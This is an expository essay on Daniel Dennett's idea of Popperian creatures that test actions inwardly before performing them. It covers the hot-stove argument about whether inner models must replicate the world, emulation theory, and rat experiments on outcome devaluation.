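# Dennett's Popperian creatures and whether an agent's inner model must replicate the world

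## What is a Popperian creature?

A Popperian creature is an animal that can discard some bad actions by an inner test before it performs them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) used the term in books from the 1990s. He named it after Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them. Dennett contrasted it with a Skinnerian creature, which learns only by acting and having the results strengthen or weaken the action. That name refers to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how reward shapes behaviour. A Popperian mouse has some chance of avoiding a cat that a Skinnerian mouse would learn about only by meeting it.

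Dennett worked out the idea long before he named it, in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", a 1975 paper about intelligence in general. The law of effect, a famous principle of psychology, fails at one point, and he introduced the inner test because he thought it could repair the law.

### The law of effect and the untried action

According to the law of effect, animals repeat actions that were followed by reward and drop the others. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, credits the law to the psychologist Edward Thorndike and dates it to 1905. Skinner later made it the centre of his own theory and called it operant conditioning. A reinforcer is an event that makes the preceding action more likely to recur, such as the arrival of food or the end of a pain.

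In *Brainstorms*, which reprints the paper, Dennett (1981) argues that psychologists held on to so simple a rule for so long because they have to explain how sensible agents come to exist. An economist can explain prices by assuming that people know what they want and act sensibly to get it. A psychologist can't make the same assumption, and placing an intelligent agent inside the brain only moves the problem. Darwin had avoided this kind of circularity by explaining well-designed animals without a designer, since variants arise blindly and most of them fail. The law of effect would explain behaviour within a single life in the same way, without requiring anything in the process to understand what it is doing. An animal starts with a large and more or less arbitrary stock of links between stimulus and response, reinforcers make the useful links more frequent, and the rest die out.

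Still, the law had a poor record. Dennett describes a history of increasingly sophisticated failures, in which behaviourists (psychologists who explained behaviour without appeal to thoughts) saved the law by inventing rewards. For instance, when animals learned something without any visible reward, behaviourists proposed that the learning itself satisfied a "curiosity drive".

The awkward cases stem from a gap in the law itself. Reinforcement works only on what an animal has done. Brain wiring that would produce a good action, but never has, gets no reinforcement because it has had no effect on the animal's surroundings. Yet people often think of a good course of action before taking it, and Dennett believed that monkeys do too. Learning by doing is also slow, and the first mistake can be fatal.

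### An inner environment

Dennett's repair was to give the animal two environments, an outer one that it lives in and an inner one that it carries around. On page 77 he describes the inner environment as nothing more than "an input-output box for providing feedback for events in the brain". Roughly, some part of the brain would enter a state that produces a certain action if it gains control of the muscles. Before it can do so, the state would act on the box, which would return a signal making the state more or less likely to gain control. The action would therefore gain or lose reinforcement without the animal moving.

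Dennett uses natural selection again to explain how a good box could arise. He supposes that mutants with such boxes appear among Skinnerian creatures. In some the box favours harmful actions, in others it makes no difference, and in a lucky few it mostly reinforces actions that would have helped the animal in the real world. Those few learn faster and more safely than their relatives, so their kind spreads. Conditioning could also reshape the box during an animal's life, and the animal would then get better at learning as well as at acting.

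Dennett deliberately keeps his description of the inner environment minimal. It is any internal region that can affect, and be affected by, features of the brain's potential control systems. He doesn't mention pictures, thoughts or understanding, because assuming them would bring back the clever little man in the head. He treats the word "environment" as a leftover from behaviourist habits of speech, and says the inner environment is just "an inner something that selects". Read literally, the 1975 account does not require the inner environment to resemble the world. An inner environment that only vetoed would qualify, provided it vetoed the right things.

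The box sorts brain events mechanically, by their physical features, so favouring one physical type of event helps the animal only if events of that type normally do the same job in controlling behaviour. When they do, Dennett thinks it becomes reasonable to credit those events with content.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something else and that the animal can use in dealing with that thing. Its content is the way it represents things as being, and the representation is correct if they are that way and incorrect if they are not. A street map, for example, represents a town. If part of its content is that the station lies north of the river, and the station lies to the south, the map is wrong. On page 80, Dennett says that an inner event gets its content from the part it normally plays in a well-designed system, and his examples of what an inner environment might select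 include accurate maps, true beliefs and sound plans. But when a state reliably stops an animal at a cliff edge, we cannot tell from that job alone whether its content is "there is a drop here", "back off", or some mixture of the two.

### Why learning might need a generator and a tester

So far Dennett has shown only that an inner environment is possible and would be useful. He also makes a much stronger claim, that all real learning relies on generate-and-test, a term from artificial intelligence programming. One part of a program, the generator, produces candidate solutions, and another, the tester, accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. An animal's inner environment would contain its tester.

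The argument, on pages 84 and 85, treats learning as self-redesign, which leaves the learner with a design it lacked before. Selecting that design from all the other possible ones takes information, which must have come from somewhere. If it all came from outside, as when a programmer rewires the machine, the machine has not learned anything. If it was all inside already, and the old design guaranteed the new one much as a tadpole's constitution guarantees a frog, the credit belongs to whatever process built the old design.

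In the remaining cases, the old design leaves the outcome open, and a random internal event or whatever input happens to arrive settles it. These unplanned contributions have no tendency to be improvements. A learner can do better than chance only if its old design can use information it already has to reject bad ones. Such a learner therefore has a source of candidates and something that rejects most of them.

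Dennett calls this argument intuitive and sketchy, but Popper (1962) gives good support for one part of it, that a learner must already have some structure to learn from experience. Popper imagines a machine that learns the laws of a little world of coloured counters through repetition alone. He argues that its builders must first have decided which things count as alike and what kind of law the machine can find.

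The argument looks weaker when it moves from "the old design must respond selectively" to "the learner generates and tests". Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before each meal and came to treat it as a sign of food. Their inherited design certainly mattered, but they had not tried out or rejected anything. Godfrey-Smith classes this as learning without a trial-and-error character. He calls animals capable of it Humean creatures, after David Hume's theory that ideas which occur together come to prompt each other. Dennett can reply that the unplanned "candidate" may simply be the input that chance delivers, which he already allows. That keeps the claim universal, but generate-and-test then means little more than responding to some things and not to others. The dispute hardly matters for Popperian creatures, because an animal that weeds out actions in advance does need something to propose them and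 something to reject them.

Dennett takes from Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher, the observation that generate-and-test works poorly unless the generator is selective. A strong chess player doesn't have to reject most bad moves, because they never come to mind. Some of an animal's knowledge about the world may therefore lie in which actions occur to it at all, and anyone who looked for that knowledge only in the tester would miss it.

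### The Tower of Generate-and-Test

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett arranges the ways of learning as floors of an imaginary building, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, which also appears in his *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Creatures on the top floor, which he named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have found out.

| Floor | What varies | What does the selecting | Example |
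|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Whole organisms, through mutation and the mixing of genes | Survival and reproduction | Inborn web-building in spiders |
| Skinnerian | Actions that the animal performs | Reward or punishment after the act | A pigeon that pecks a disc more often because grain follows |
| Popperian | Actions that the animal has not yet performed | An inner environment | A rat that has explored an empty maze and later goes quickly to food placed there |
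| Gregorian | Ideas and methods that other individuals have discovered | The collective experience of many, handed on through language and tools | A walker who reads a warning sign and keeps off a frozen lake |

Dennett warns on page 83 that the scheme is "outrageously oversimplified". The floors mark gains in cognitive power, but they almost certainly don't match clear-cut periods of evolution, because different lineages reached them unevenly and with much overlap. The examples need the same caution. The pigeon illustrates Skinnerian learning, but Dennett points out that Skinner's followers never showed that pigeons can do nothing better.

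It is also somewhat unclear whether an animal can belong to more than one category. Godfrey-Smith reads Dennett as mostly treating the categories as exclusive, so that an animal that becomes Skinnerian stops being Darwinian, but he prefers nested categories for his own purposes. The nested reading better fits page 92 of *Kinds of Minds*, where Dennett says that human beings are Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian all at once.

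Godfrey-Smith uses a survey of learning in invertebrates to consider the order in which kinds of learning evolved. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that every animal able to learn from the results of its own actions can also learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did, while many animals, including the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with its 302 neurons, learn only by association. Dennett's tower would then be missing a level for these animals. The evidence is weak because it treats an ability as absent from a species if nobody has reported it, and some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning.

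It is therefore safer to treat "Popperian" as the name of an ability than of a type of animal, because the same rat may test one action internally before acting and learn about another by trying it and failing.

### Hypotheses that die in our stead

In a 1975 paper, Dennett wrote that the advantage of an inner environment is that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase he credited to Popper. Writers often trace the phrase to Popper's lecture "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind", which he gave in 1977 and published in 1978. But Dennett's paper predates the lecture, and Popper had been using the image for years.

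An early form of the idea appears on page 52 of *Conjectures and Refutations*, where Popper compares Einstein with an amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but Einstein looks for his errors. Popper describes this critical attitude as an attempt to make our theories "suffer in our stead". People without it perish with their theories, and Popper mentions a story about an Indian community that died out because it held all life to be holy, including the lives of tigers. A few years later, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) writes that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead", whereas the believer, animal or human, perishes with the false belief.

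Neither passage has Dennett's exact words. A likely source for them is "Of Clouds and Clocks", a lecture Popper gave in 1965. Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, quotes a note from it saying that organisms learn from their mistakes by setting up controls that suppress certain possible trials, some of which their ancestors may have carried out. This is very nearly the idea of an inner environment, and it predates Dennett's paper by ten years.

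Dennett borrowed the idea from Popper but extended it to animals without language. In the 1968 paper, Popper argues that criticism requires language, because people can examine and reject a theory only once it exists outside the body, in words. On that view, a rat cannot let its hypotheses die in its place, and Popper's scientist would be one of Dennett's Gregorian creatures.

Popper and Dennett also differ over what survives the test. Popper says that by a theory's fitness he means its truth, not merely its usefulness. Dennett's 1975 account does not require truth. Selection keeps the boxes whose verdicts benefit the creature, whether or not the boxes contain anything true.

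### What the inner environment has to contain

In 1996 Dennett said more about what the inner environment contains. He called it a filter, and argued on page 88 that no filter does better than a coin toss unless it holds a lot of information about the outer world and its regularities. In this sense a Popperian creature has an inner model, meaning any inner state that carries information about what follows from what and that the animal uses to choose its actions. This definition is broad enough to cover both a detailed map of a maze and a crude rule that links steep drops with injury.

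Learning researchers make a related distinction between model-based and model-free choice. Suppose a commuter can take two roads to work. If she takes the left-hand road because it has usually been quicker, her choice is model-free, as Skinnerian learning is, because she relies on a value learned from past trips. Now suppose she hears that the bridge has closed. She knows that the left-hand road crosses the bridge, so she predicts that it will not get her to work and turns right. That choice is model-based, because she relies on a predicted outcome that she has never experienced.

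Much Popperian testing is model-based, but it doesn't have to be. Dennett counts a human infant's inborn fear of a visible drop as a Popperian filter, and a fear can stop an infant from acting even if the infant hasn't predicted the consequences in any detail.

Information can also take forms that look nothing like its subject. A traveller can learn about trains from a railway timetable, which looks nothing like a train. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, suggested in 1943 that the brain carries a small-scale model of reality and tries out actions on it, which sounds more like a toy railway than a timetable. Dennett warns against imagining a replica, an inner copy that reproduces the world's own causal processes as well as information about them. A replica of a hot stove, for example, would have to be hot. Many kinds of inner environment are possible between one that only vetoes actions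 and one that is a miniature world. How closely must an inner environment resemble the world for the actions selected in it to turn out well when the animal performs them?

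## What does the hot-stove argument show?

Dennett argued on pages 88 to 90 of *Kinds of Minds* that an inner environment does not have to be a replica of the world. His best-known example, a little hot stove inside the head, proves less than it seems to because it rules out only an inner stove that is really hot, which hardly anyone has believed in. The more interesting claim, that an inner environment needn't be built like the world, rests on an example a few lines later about pilots who learn from a book.

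### The argument step by step

Dennett starts from the premise that a Popperian creature needs a filter, and that the filter needs information about the world to do better than a coin toss. The actions the filter favours must "more often than not" be ones that would also do well in the world. A coin toss could meet that standard only if a person or process with true information had biased the coin.

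The demand for information is sound, but "more often than not" is the wrong standard. If ninety of every hundred actions open to an animal are harmless, a coin toss that passes half of them at random will pass mostly harmless ones without using any information about them. Where only one action in a hundred succeeds, a filter that raised the rate to one in five would help greatly, though most of the actions it passed would still fail. The right standard is whether the animal does better with the filter than without it, which requires the filter's output to correlate with how the actions would turn out.

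Dennett then turns to flight simulators, where pilots practise for emergencies that could kill them in the air and learn which moves work. But he thinks simulators mislead in one respect, because they reproduce the real world too literally. If an animal's inner environment copied every physical process in the world, the stove in it would be "hot enough to actually burn the little finger in your head". The creature needs only the information that hot stoves burn fingers, in a form that can deter it when it tries out the action inwardly.

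Finally, Dennett replaces the simulator with a book that explains every contingency pilots might meet in the cockpit. He concedes that reading might be a less powerful method, but he considers it equally Popperian and "hugely better than trial-and-error in the sky". He concludes that Popperian creatures all have accurate information, inherited or acquired, about the world they will probably encounter, in a form that lets it affect which actions they select.

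An earlier version of the passage, on pages 375 and 376 of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, mentions the hot stove in parentheses but not the flight simulator or the book. Dennett also set different conditions on the information in the two versions. In 1995 he wanted it structured so that we can explain without miracles how it got into the creature, how it stays there and how it influences the choice of action. In 1996 he asked for accurate information that takes effect when an inner trial calls on it. The 1995 condition guards against hiding a clever little man in the filter, but the 1996 condition is easier to apply to a particular animal, since an experimenter can check whether the information changes what the animal does.

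The book is the most important addition because it gives Dennett his only example of training that works without a simulation, alongside the absurd case he warns against.

### What would count as a replica?

How much the argument proves depends on what a replica is supposed to have in common with the original.

A causal copy of a hot stove would have the stove's physical powers, so it would burn whatever touched it. A structural copy would have parts related to each other as the parts of the stove and the hand are. For example, one quantity in the brain might rise and fall with the burner's temperature and another with the hand's distance, and the two might interact as heat and distance do, while the brain stayed at body temperature. An informational copy would contain every fact about the stove in some format, perhaps as a long list.

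The hot-stove argument rules out only a causal copy. A little hot stove in the brain would damage it, and an inner trial that burnt the animal would lack the safety that makes inner trials worthwhile. Neither problem affects a structural copy. An engineer's computer model of a furnace can reach a simulated 1,500 degrees without the computer getting that hot.

Even a flight simulator, which may have real switches and a real seat, is not a causal copy where it matters, because a pilot's fatal mistake in it kills nobody. It is literal in that it works through a flight moment by moment, with controls and instruments that affect one another much as they do in an aircraft. So Dennett's complaint that simulators are too literal can't be the same as his complaint about the stove. A simulator is a structural copy with some real hardware attached, and the absurdity of the burning finger gives us no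 reason to reject it.

Dennett partly accepts the demand for an informational copy. He requires plenty of accurate information but not all of it, and on page 93 he remarks that the environment offers more than even "a cognitive angel" could use. A creature that has to avoid burns needs some sign of which stoves are hot, but it doesn't need to know who made them.

### What the pilots' book adds

Dennett uses the book to argue that an inner model need not be a structural copy. Sentences about a stall, in which the wings lose their lift, have no parts that behave like wings or air. If a pilot can use such sentences to rule out a fatal move, information can guide action without a working model of the aircraft.

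The obvious weakness is that a book selects nothing until someone reads it. A pilot who reads that pulling the nose up too far will stall the aircraft may picture the cockpit and imagine pulling back on the controls and feeling the aircraft drop. In that case the structural copy has only moved from the simulator into her head. Dennett requires that the information produce its effect "when called upon", but he doesn't explain what calls upon it.

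The example works only if the book's reader is much simpler. Suppose the book just lists a forbidden move for each warning light, and a mechanical device looks up the light and locks the lever. The device has no picture of the flight, but it still prevents some fatal mistakes. So Dennett's conclusion holds, at least where somebody could write the list in advance.

A book with a page for every situation would often be too long to use. An aircraft with twenty warning lights, each either on or off, can show 1,048,576 combinations. A usable book would state general principles, and the pilot would have to work out what they imply for her case. With a simulator, she can set up the new combination and see what happens.

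In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Herbert Simon, from whom Dennett took the point about selective generators, distinguished informational from computational equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if we can recover each from the other. A flat line drawing of a wire cube is not informationally equivalent to a three-dimensional picture of the cube, because the drawing fits two different cubes, depending on which face we take to be the front. Two representations are computationally equivalent if we can also draw the same conclusions from both with about the same effort.

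A complete book and a good simulator could contain the same information, but a pilot could need far longer to find out from the book what happens if the left engine fails in a storm. An animal with one second to decide can use only the information it can retrieve in that second, so Dennett concedes more than he seems to when he admits that the book might be less powerful.

### Does anyone believe in the little hot stove?

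One possible objection is that Dennett attacks a view nobody holds. Kenneth Craik suggested that the brain contains a small-scale model of reality, but he did not claim that a model of a hot stove could burn anything. Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) summarises a long debate about mental images between the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn. Kosslyn has defended about as literal a view as anyone, and even he claims only that the representations behind visual images are, in a specific sense, like pictures. Pylyshyn replies that we can learn nothing about the format of images from experiments on imagery.

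The evidence on Kosslyn's side concerns spatial layout. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) describes a patient whom Martha Farah and colleagues tested before and after an operation to remove one of her occipital lobes, which process vision. In each test, she imagined walking towards an object, such as the side of a bus, until its ends reached the edges of what she could picture. After the operation, she reached that point farther from the object, as if her imagined field of view had shrunk. One patient is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that neighbouring points in an imagined scene have neighbouring places in the brain. That would be a strong structural likeness, but it wouldn't require anything in the brain to match the size of the imagined object.

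The objection is fair if Dennett meant to refute other theorists, who can all agree that the stove in the head is cold. But he presents the hot-stove argument as a warning against a way of thinking, and it has some value as one. A causal copy of the stove would put the animal off by burning it, so if the copy is cold, we need another explanation of why the inner trial puts the animal off. An inner model could correctly predict a finger at 200 degrees and still leave the animal willing to touch the stove. A filter has to predict what would happen and also evaluate it as bad, and it's easy to forget the evaluation if we think of the inner environment as a miniature world. Dennett suggests that the body often supplies this evaluation through reactions such as nausea or fear.

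### Imagining a touch

Simulation theories of thought raise a more serious objection. Shanahan takes three assumptions from the physiologist Germund Hesslow: the brain can activate its motor areas without moving the body, it can activate its sensory areas when there is nothing to sense, and, through learned associations, an imagined movement can produce sensory activity like that which would follow a real one. *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow's 2012 restatement, describes this imagined sensory activity as resembling the normal kind. So when someone imagines touching a hot stove, part of the machinery for feeling a burn may actually run, which looks like part of a causal copy.

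However, it copies the person's response to the stove rather than the stove itself. Nothing in the brain heats up and no skin blisters. Dennett denied that an inner environment must reproduce all the physical processes of the outer world, and he can accept that some creatures reuse a few of their own bodily processes.

Shanahan also leaves open how much reuse there is. The same circuits might serve for real and imagined action, or the brain might have a separate set built to the same plan. Separate circuits would explain why brain damage can impair perception but leave visual imagery intact, and would help explain how people tell fantasy from fact. Shared circuits would more easily explain the voices that some people with schizophrenia hear. In either case, he says, simulated activity need not faithfully reproduce the real kind, and if it doesn't, it is unsurprising that people describe their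 imagery as hazy and fragmentary.

Grush's emulation theory is more explicit about what the inner machinery has to do. An emulator is a circuit that receives a copy of each command the brain sends to the muscles and predicts what the senses will report as a result. During a real movement, the brain corrects the prediction in the light of what the senses do report. In the simplest case, with a single quantity such as the angle of the elbow, the rule is:

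corrected estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the senses are more reliable compared with the prediction. If the emulator predicts 80 degrees, the sensory reading is 90 and K is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 83. On Grush's account, the brain imagines a movement by keeping the command from reaching the muscles and in effect setting K to zero, so the senses don't correct the predictions.

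Grush compares this to a pilot in a flight simulator. He contrasts it with the theory that activity in the motor areas is enough for imagery, which he likens to a pilot moving her hands and feet with no controls attached to anything. Nothing would turn her movements into simulated instrument readings.

Grush uses the comparison that Dennett found misleading, but he doesn't insist that an emulator be a structural copy. It could be a lookup table of past commands and their results, which is close to the pilots' book. Or it could be an "articulated" model, with a component for each important variable of the body and the same interactions between them. Grush says either kind will do for the basic job of predicting feedback. He assumes something closer to the articulated kind for the rest of his theory, and treats the choice as a matter for experiment. He also grants that the brain's models of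 its surroundings are often "schematic, incomplete, and inaccurate".

Phantom limbs illustrate how an emulator could be wrong. Some people who have lost an arm can move the arm they still seem to feel, while others feel it as frozen. In people with a frozen phantom, the arm was commonly paralyzed for a period before the amputation. Grush suggests that during this period the emulator learned that no command changes the feedback from the arm, and that it has predicted the same thing ever since. He credits the pattern to a personal communication from the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran and says that it has exceptions. If Grush is right, the emulator stores what used to follow from a command, and can keep doing so when there is no longer an arm to copy.

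Grush's most useful example is a robot called Murphy, which Bartlett Mel described in 1988. Murphy had to reach for objects with a three-jointed arm without hitting obstacles, while a camera fed an image of the scene to a 64-by-64 grid of units. At first it moved its real arm and often had to back out of dead ends. Meanwhile, the units learned to predict their next input from the activity of their neighbours and the command to the arm. After enough practice, Murphy could disconnect the arm and the camera, move the image of the arm around the grid until it found a clear path, and then carry out the whole movement in one go.

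Murphy is a Popperian machine, and no component of its grid corresponds to the arm. A given unit may be active because of the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next. The grid predicts only what the camera would show. A different emulator might have components for the joints and work out the camera's view from those, but Murphy found its way round the obstacles without them.

Wilson (2004), in *Motoric emulation may contribute to perceiving imitable stimuli*, listed the equivalence of images and raw sensations among the open questions for Grush's theory. Later experiments point to a partial overlap in brain activity between imagining touch or pain and feeling it. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), 121 people imagined themselves in pain, and activity rose in a network of regions involved in real physical pain, including the somatosensory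 cortex, which processes touch. But such overlap is weak evidence that imagining repeats the same process, since each region contains a vast number of cells and has more than one function.

Chivukula, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural encoding of actual and imagined touch within human posterior parietal cortex*, recorded from individual cells in one participant, a woman paralyzed by a spinal injury. The electrodes were in a part of her brain that combines information from several senses. On some trials an experimenter rubbed her cheek or shoulder, and on others she imagined the same touch. When she imagined a touch on her cheek, the pattern of activity was more like the pattern for a real touch on the cheek than for one on the shoulder.

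But fewer cells responded to imagined touch than to real touch, and the resemblance began when she heard the word "cheek", before the signal to start imagining. The cells may therefore have been responding to the meaning of the word, or she may have been attending to that part of her body. Chivukula and colleagues list these possibilities and say their recordings can't show whether the cells play any causal role.

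Research on pain is more directly relevant to the hot-stove argument. In *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025) scanned nine people for more than seven hours each and compared real with imagined pain at eight places on the body. Both activated regions that process painful stimuli, but imagined pain did not reliably reproduce in any region the patterns specific to pain at one place on the body. The patterns that real and imagined pain shared were spread widely through the brain, particularly in areas not tied to a single sense.

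The study scanned only nine people, and a scanner can miss fine detail. Still, the result suggests that someone who imagines touching a stove gets something like a general warning of pain, without feeling a faint burn in the finger. That warning could be enough to keep her hand away.

### A stove in numbers

A small calculation shows how little an inner environment can contain and still select well, and when having so little becomes costly. Suppose a cook keeps coming across stoves with an indicator light. If the light is on, the stove is hot with probability 0.9. If it is off, the probability is 0.05. Touching the stove with a bare hand pays 2 if it is cool, because it saves time, and −10 if it is hot. Using a cloth pays 1 either way. The average value of touching is:

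- light on: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.8
- light off: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4

The cook should use the cloth when the light is on and her bare hand when it is off. If the light is on at half the stoves she meets, she then averages 1.2 per stove. She would average −1.35 if she tossed a coin to choose between hand and cloth, and −3.7 if she always used her bare hand.

Very different inner environments lead to the right choices. The cook might have a simulator in which she imagines touching a lit stove ten times, gets burnt nine times and averages the results. She might have a table of the two probabilities and the payoffs, which she uses to do the sums above. Or she might have only an aversion to the light, which makes her reach for the cloth. She averages 1.2 in all three cases, but only the simulator contains anything resembling an event at a stove.

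The probabilities in the table don't even have to be accurate. Touching is worth 2 − 12p, where p is the probability that the stove is hot, so it beats the cloth whenever p is below 1/12. A cook who believed the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.01 would make the same choices.

If the cook gets a glove that makes touching worth 2 whether the stove is hot or cool, the imagined burns in the simulator become harmless, or she changes one payoff in the table from −10 to 2. Either way, she now touches lit stoves too. The cook with the aversion still reaches for the cloth and loses 1 every time she meets a lit stove. The aversion also misleads her if she wants a hot stove to cook on and sees one lit stove and one unlit. It steers her to the unlit stove, which is hot one time in twenty.

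A table can also fail if it stores the wrong things. Suppose the cook had stored only the finished values, −8.8 and 1.4. She would have no entry to correct when she put on the glove, because each number combines the chance of a burn with how bad a burn would be. Her choice would be model-free, like the commuter's choice of the left-hand road because it has usually been quicker.

| What the cook has to go on | Light off | Light on | Light on, with the glove | Wants a hot stove |
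|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Touches | Uses the cloth | Touches | Picks the lit stove |
| Table of probabilities and payoffs | Touches | Uses the cloth | Touches | Picks the lit stove |
| Stored values of touching | Touches | Uses the cloth | Uses the cloth | Has nothing to go on |
| Aversion to the light | Touches | Uses the cloth | Uses the cloth | Picks the unlit stove |

In these cases the cook can adapt if she keeps her information about stoves separate from what she wants from them, and a plain table lets her do that as well as a simulator does. A simulator is more useful when her questions vary more. Suppose she switches off a stove that is 160 degrees hotter than the room, and the difference halves every ten minutes. If she can safely touch the stove once the difference is down to 20 degrees, she has to wait half an hour. With a simulator that included the halving rule, she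 could find the waiting time for a stove at any temperature, whereas a table would need a separate entry for each temperature. If she only wants to avoid burns and always has a cloth to hand, she doesn't need the rule.

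## Which animals test actions inwardly, and how simple can the test be?

The number of Popperian animals depends on what counts as an inner test. Dennett includes nearly all vertebrates and many invertebrates, whereas Godfrey-Smith is confident only about human beings, though they hardly disagree about what the animals can do. A narrower question, whether an animal ever holds back from an action because it predicts a bad outcome, is easier to study in a laboratory. Rats do hold back for this reason, but not with every action or at every stage of learning.

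### The bodily tribunal

In *Kinds of Minds* (pp. 92–93), Dennett counts an animal as Popperian if it uses general information about its environment to sort its options before acting. He says mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and "even many invertebrates" can do this. If any purely Skinnerian creatures exist, he expects them to be simple invertebrates.

Many animals can test actions inwardly, so the test can't demand much of a brain. Dennett calls one simple kind the bodily tribunal. An animal considers an action, and its body reacts with nausea, dizziness or fear, which makes the animal unlikely to carry it out. The reaction may be out of date or short-sighted, but Dennett thinks it is more reliable than a coin toss. Evolution could therefore discourage dangerous actions by making them unpleasant to think about, without making them unthinkable.

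Dennett's example of an inherited verdict is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described in 1960. A sheet of strong glass covers a shallow surface on one side and a deep drop on the other, with a board across the middle. Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged six to fourteen months. All 27 who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once. Only three crawled over the drop, although the infants' mothers called to them from across the glass. Dennett treats this fear as innate. The infants have never had a bad fall, so he attributes their caution to their ancestors' experience.

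Later research makes that explanation doubtful for human infants. Joseph Campos and colleagues found in 1992 that, among infants of the same age, those with some crawling experience were warier of the drop. In 2000, Karen Adolph reported on nine-month-olds who were good at sitting but new to crawling. When sitting, they avoided leaning across gaps too wide for them, but many crawled straight into equally risky gaps. Their caution seems to reflect what they know about their bodies' abilities in one posture, not a general wariness of drops. Chicks avoid the deep side within a day of hatching, so some animals probably do inherit such a filter.

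Dennett's other example is a rat that eats a new food, is injected with a drug that makes it ill, and then refuses anything that looks or smells like that food. (He says the drug makes the rat vomit, but rats can't vomit.) The rat acquires this filter from a single bad experience. Both filters reject something safe, since the glass is solid and the food was harmless, but Dennett thinks these mistakes do less harm than a fall or a real poisoning would.

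### Does a filter have to assess consequences?

Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett has mishandled his own hierarchy. If an animal counts as Popperian whenever it uses experience to filter its actions, then classical conditioning is enough. Suppose a fish has learned that a shadow on the water comes just before a heron strikes, and now freezes when it sees such a shadow. The fish has used information about its environment to avoid swimming on, without trying out the idea of swimming on and rejecting it.

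A low bar for inner testing also breaks the order of Dennett's tower, in which Skinnerian creatures come before Popperian ones. In Godfrey-Smith's survey, the nematode worm learns only by association. It avoids food that has made it sick, and he suggests that classical conditioning may explain this. If this learned avoidance counts as an inner test, the worm is Popperian without first being Skinnerian.

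Godfrey-Smith therefore requires an internal assessor of consequences, a part of the animal that predicts an action's results and rejects the action if they are bad. Without one, he argues, the animal hasn't moved the "test" part of generate-and-test inside itself. He suspects that internal testing may require causal reasoning and is probably difficult to evolve. People can do it, and he thinks some mammals and birds may be able to.

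Dennett (2018) took up much the same question in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck. He admitted that he had said too little about how Skinnerian creatures could evolve into Popperian ones, and he sketched some creatures in between. Their learning mechanisms have built-in hints, and they rank their options by the feelings those options immediately arouse.

In a 1966 experiment that illustrates such a hint, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour, whereas rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. Rats seem predisposed to link illness to something they ate, which is usually a good guess outside a laboratory.

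Dennett then asks whether a rat with a taste aversion is Popperian, and doesn't give a plain yes or no. The rat has a design improvement "with a Popperian rationale", but an experimenter can easily trick it because it relies too mindlessly on smell. It has a "cheap substitute" for a model that involves more comprehension.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how broadly to apply the word "Popperian". Dennett and Godfrey-Smith can agree that the rat's aversion filters its behaviour, that the rat understands very little, and that an animal that works out consequences has something better. If Dennett calls both animals Popperian, he loses only the ability to use the term to distinguish them.

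However, it is unclear whether the rat tests anything. Dennett describes the body as passing judgment on a "contemplated act". But a rat that sniffs the food and turns away need not be contemplating an act, because the smell is present and may disgust it directly. An inner test requires the animal to respond to something absent, the result of an action it hasn't performed. To look for such a response, an experimenter can make a food disgusting, take it away, and see whether the rat still works for it.

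### Working for a food that has gone bad

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments at Cambridge in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

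All the rats had been ill, so general sickness can't explain the difference in pressing. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing the lever and tasting something nasty. Pressing had only ever brought them food they liked at the time, so according to the law of effect, both groups should have pressed equally. The rats must have stored some connection between the lever and the particular food, and combined it with what they had since learned about that food.

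Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and it has become the standard laboratory test of whether an animal acts on a predicted outcome. An animal that relies only on a stored value for pressing should keep pressing, just as the cook put on the glove when she relied on stored values.

Researchers can also devalue a food by letting an animal fill up on it instead of making the animal ill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, from 2026, describes mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid. Before one test, the mice could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a different flavour. Pressing earned no reward in either test. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, although they had drunk about the same amount before both tests.

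In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues tested whether rats link a food with the action that produces it or only with the object they act on. A lever that reminds a rat of a disgusting food might become unattractive, so the rat could press it less without having linked the food with pressing. Dickinson and colleagues instead used a pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole was the same either way, so the rats must have stored something about the two actions.

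To judge how much a predicted food is worth when hungry, a rat apparently must have tasted that food while hungry before. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food new to them. He then made them hungry and tested them without delivering any food. They pressed no more than rats that weren't hungry, unless they had already had a chance to eat that food while hungry.

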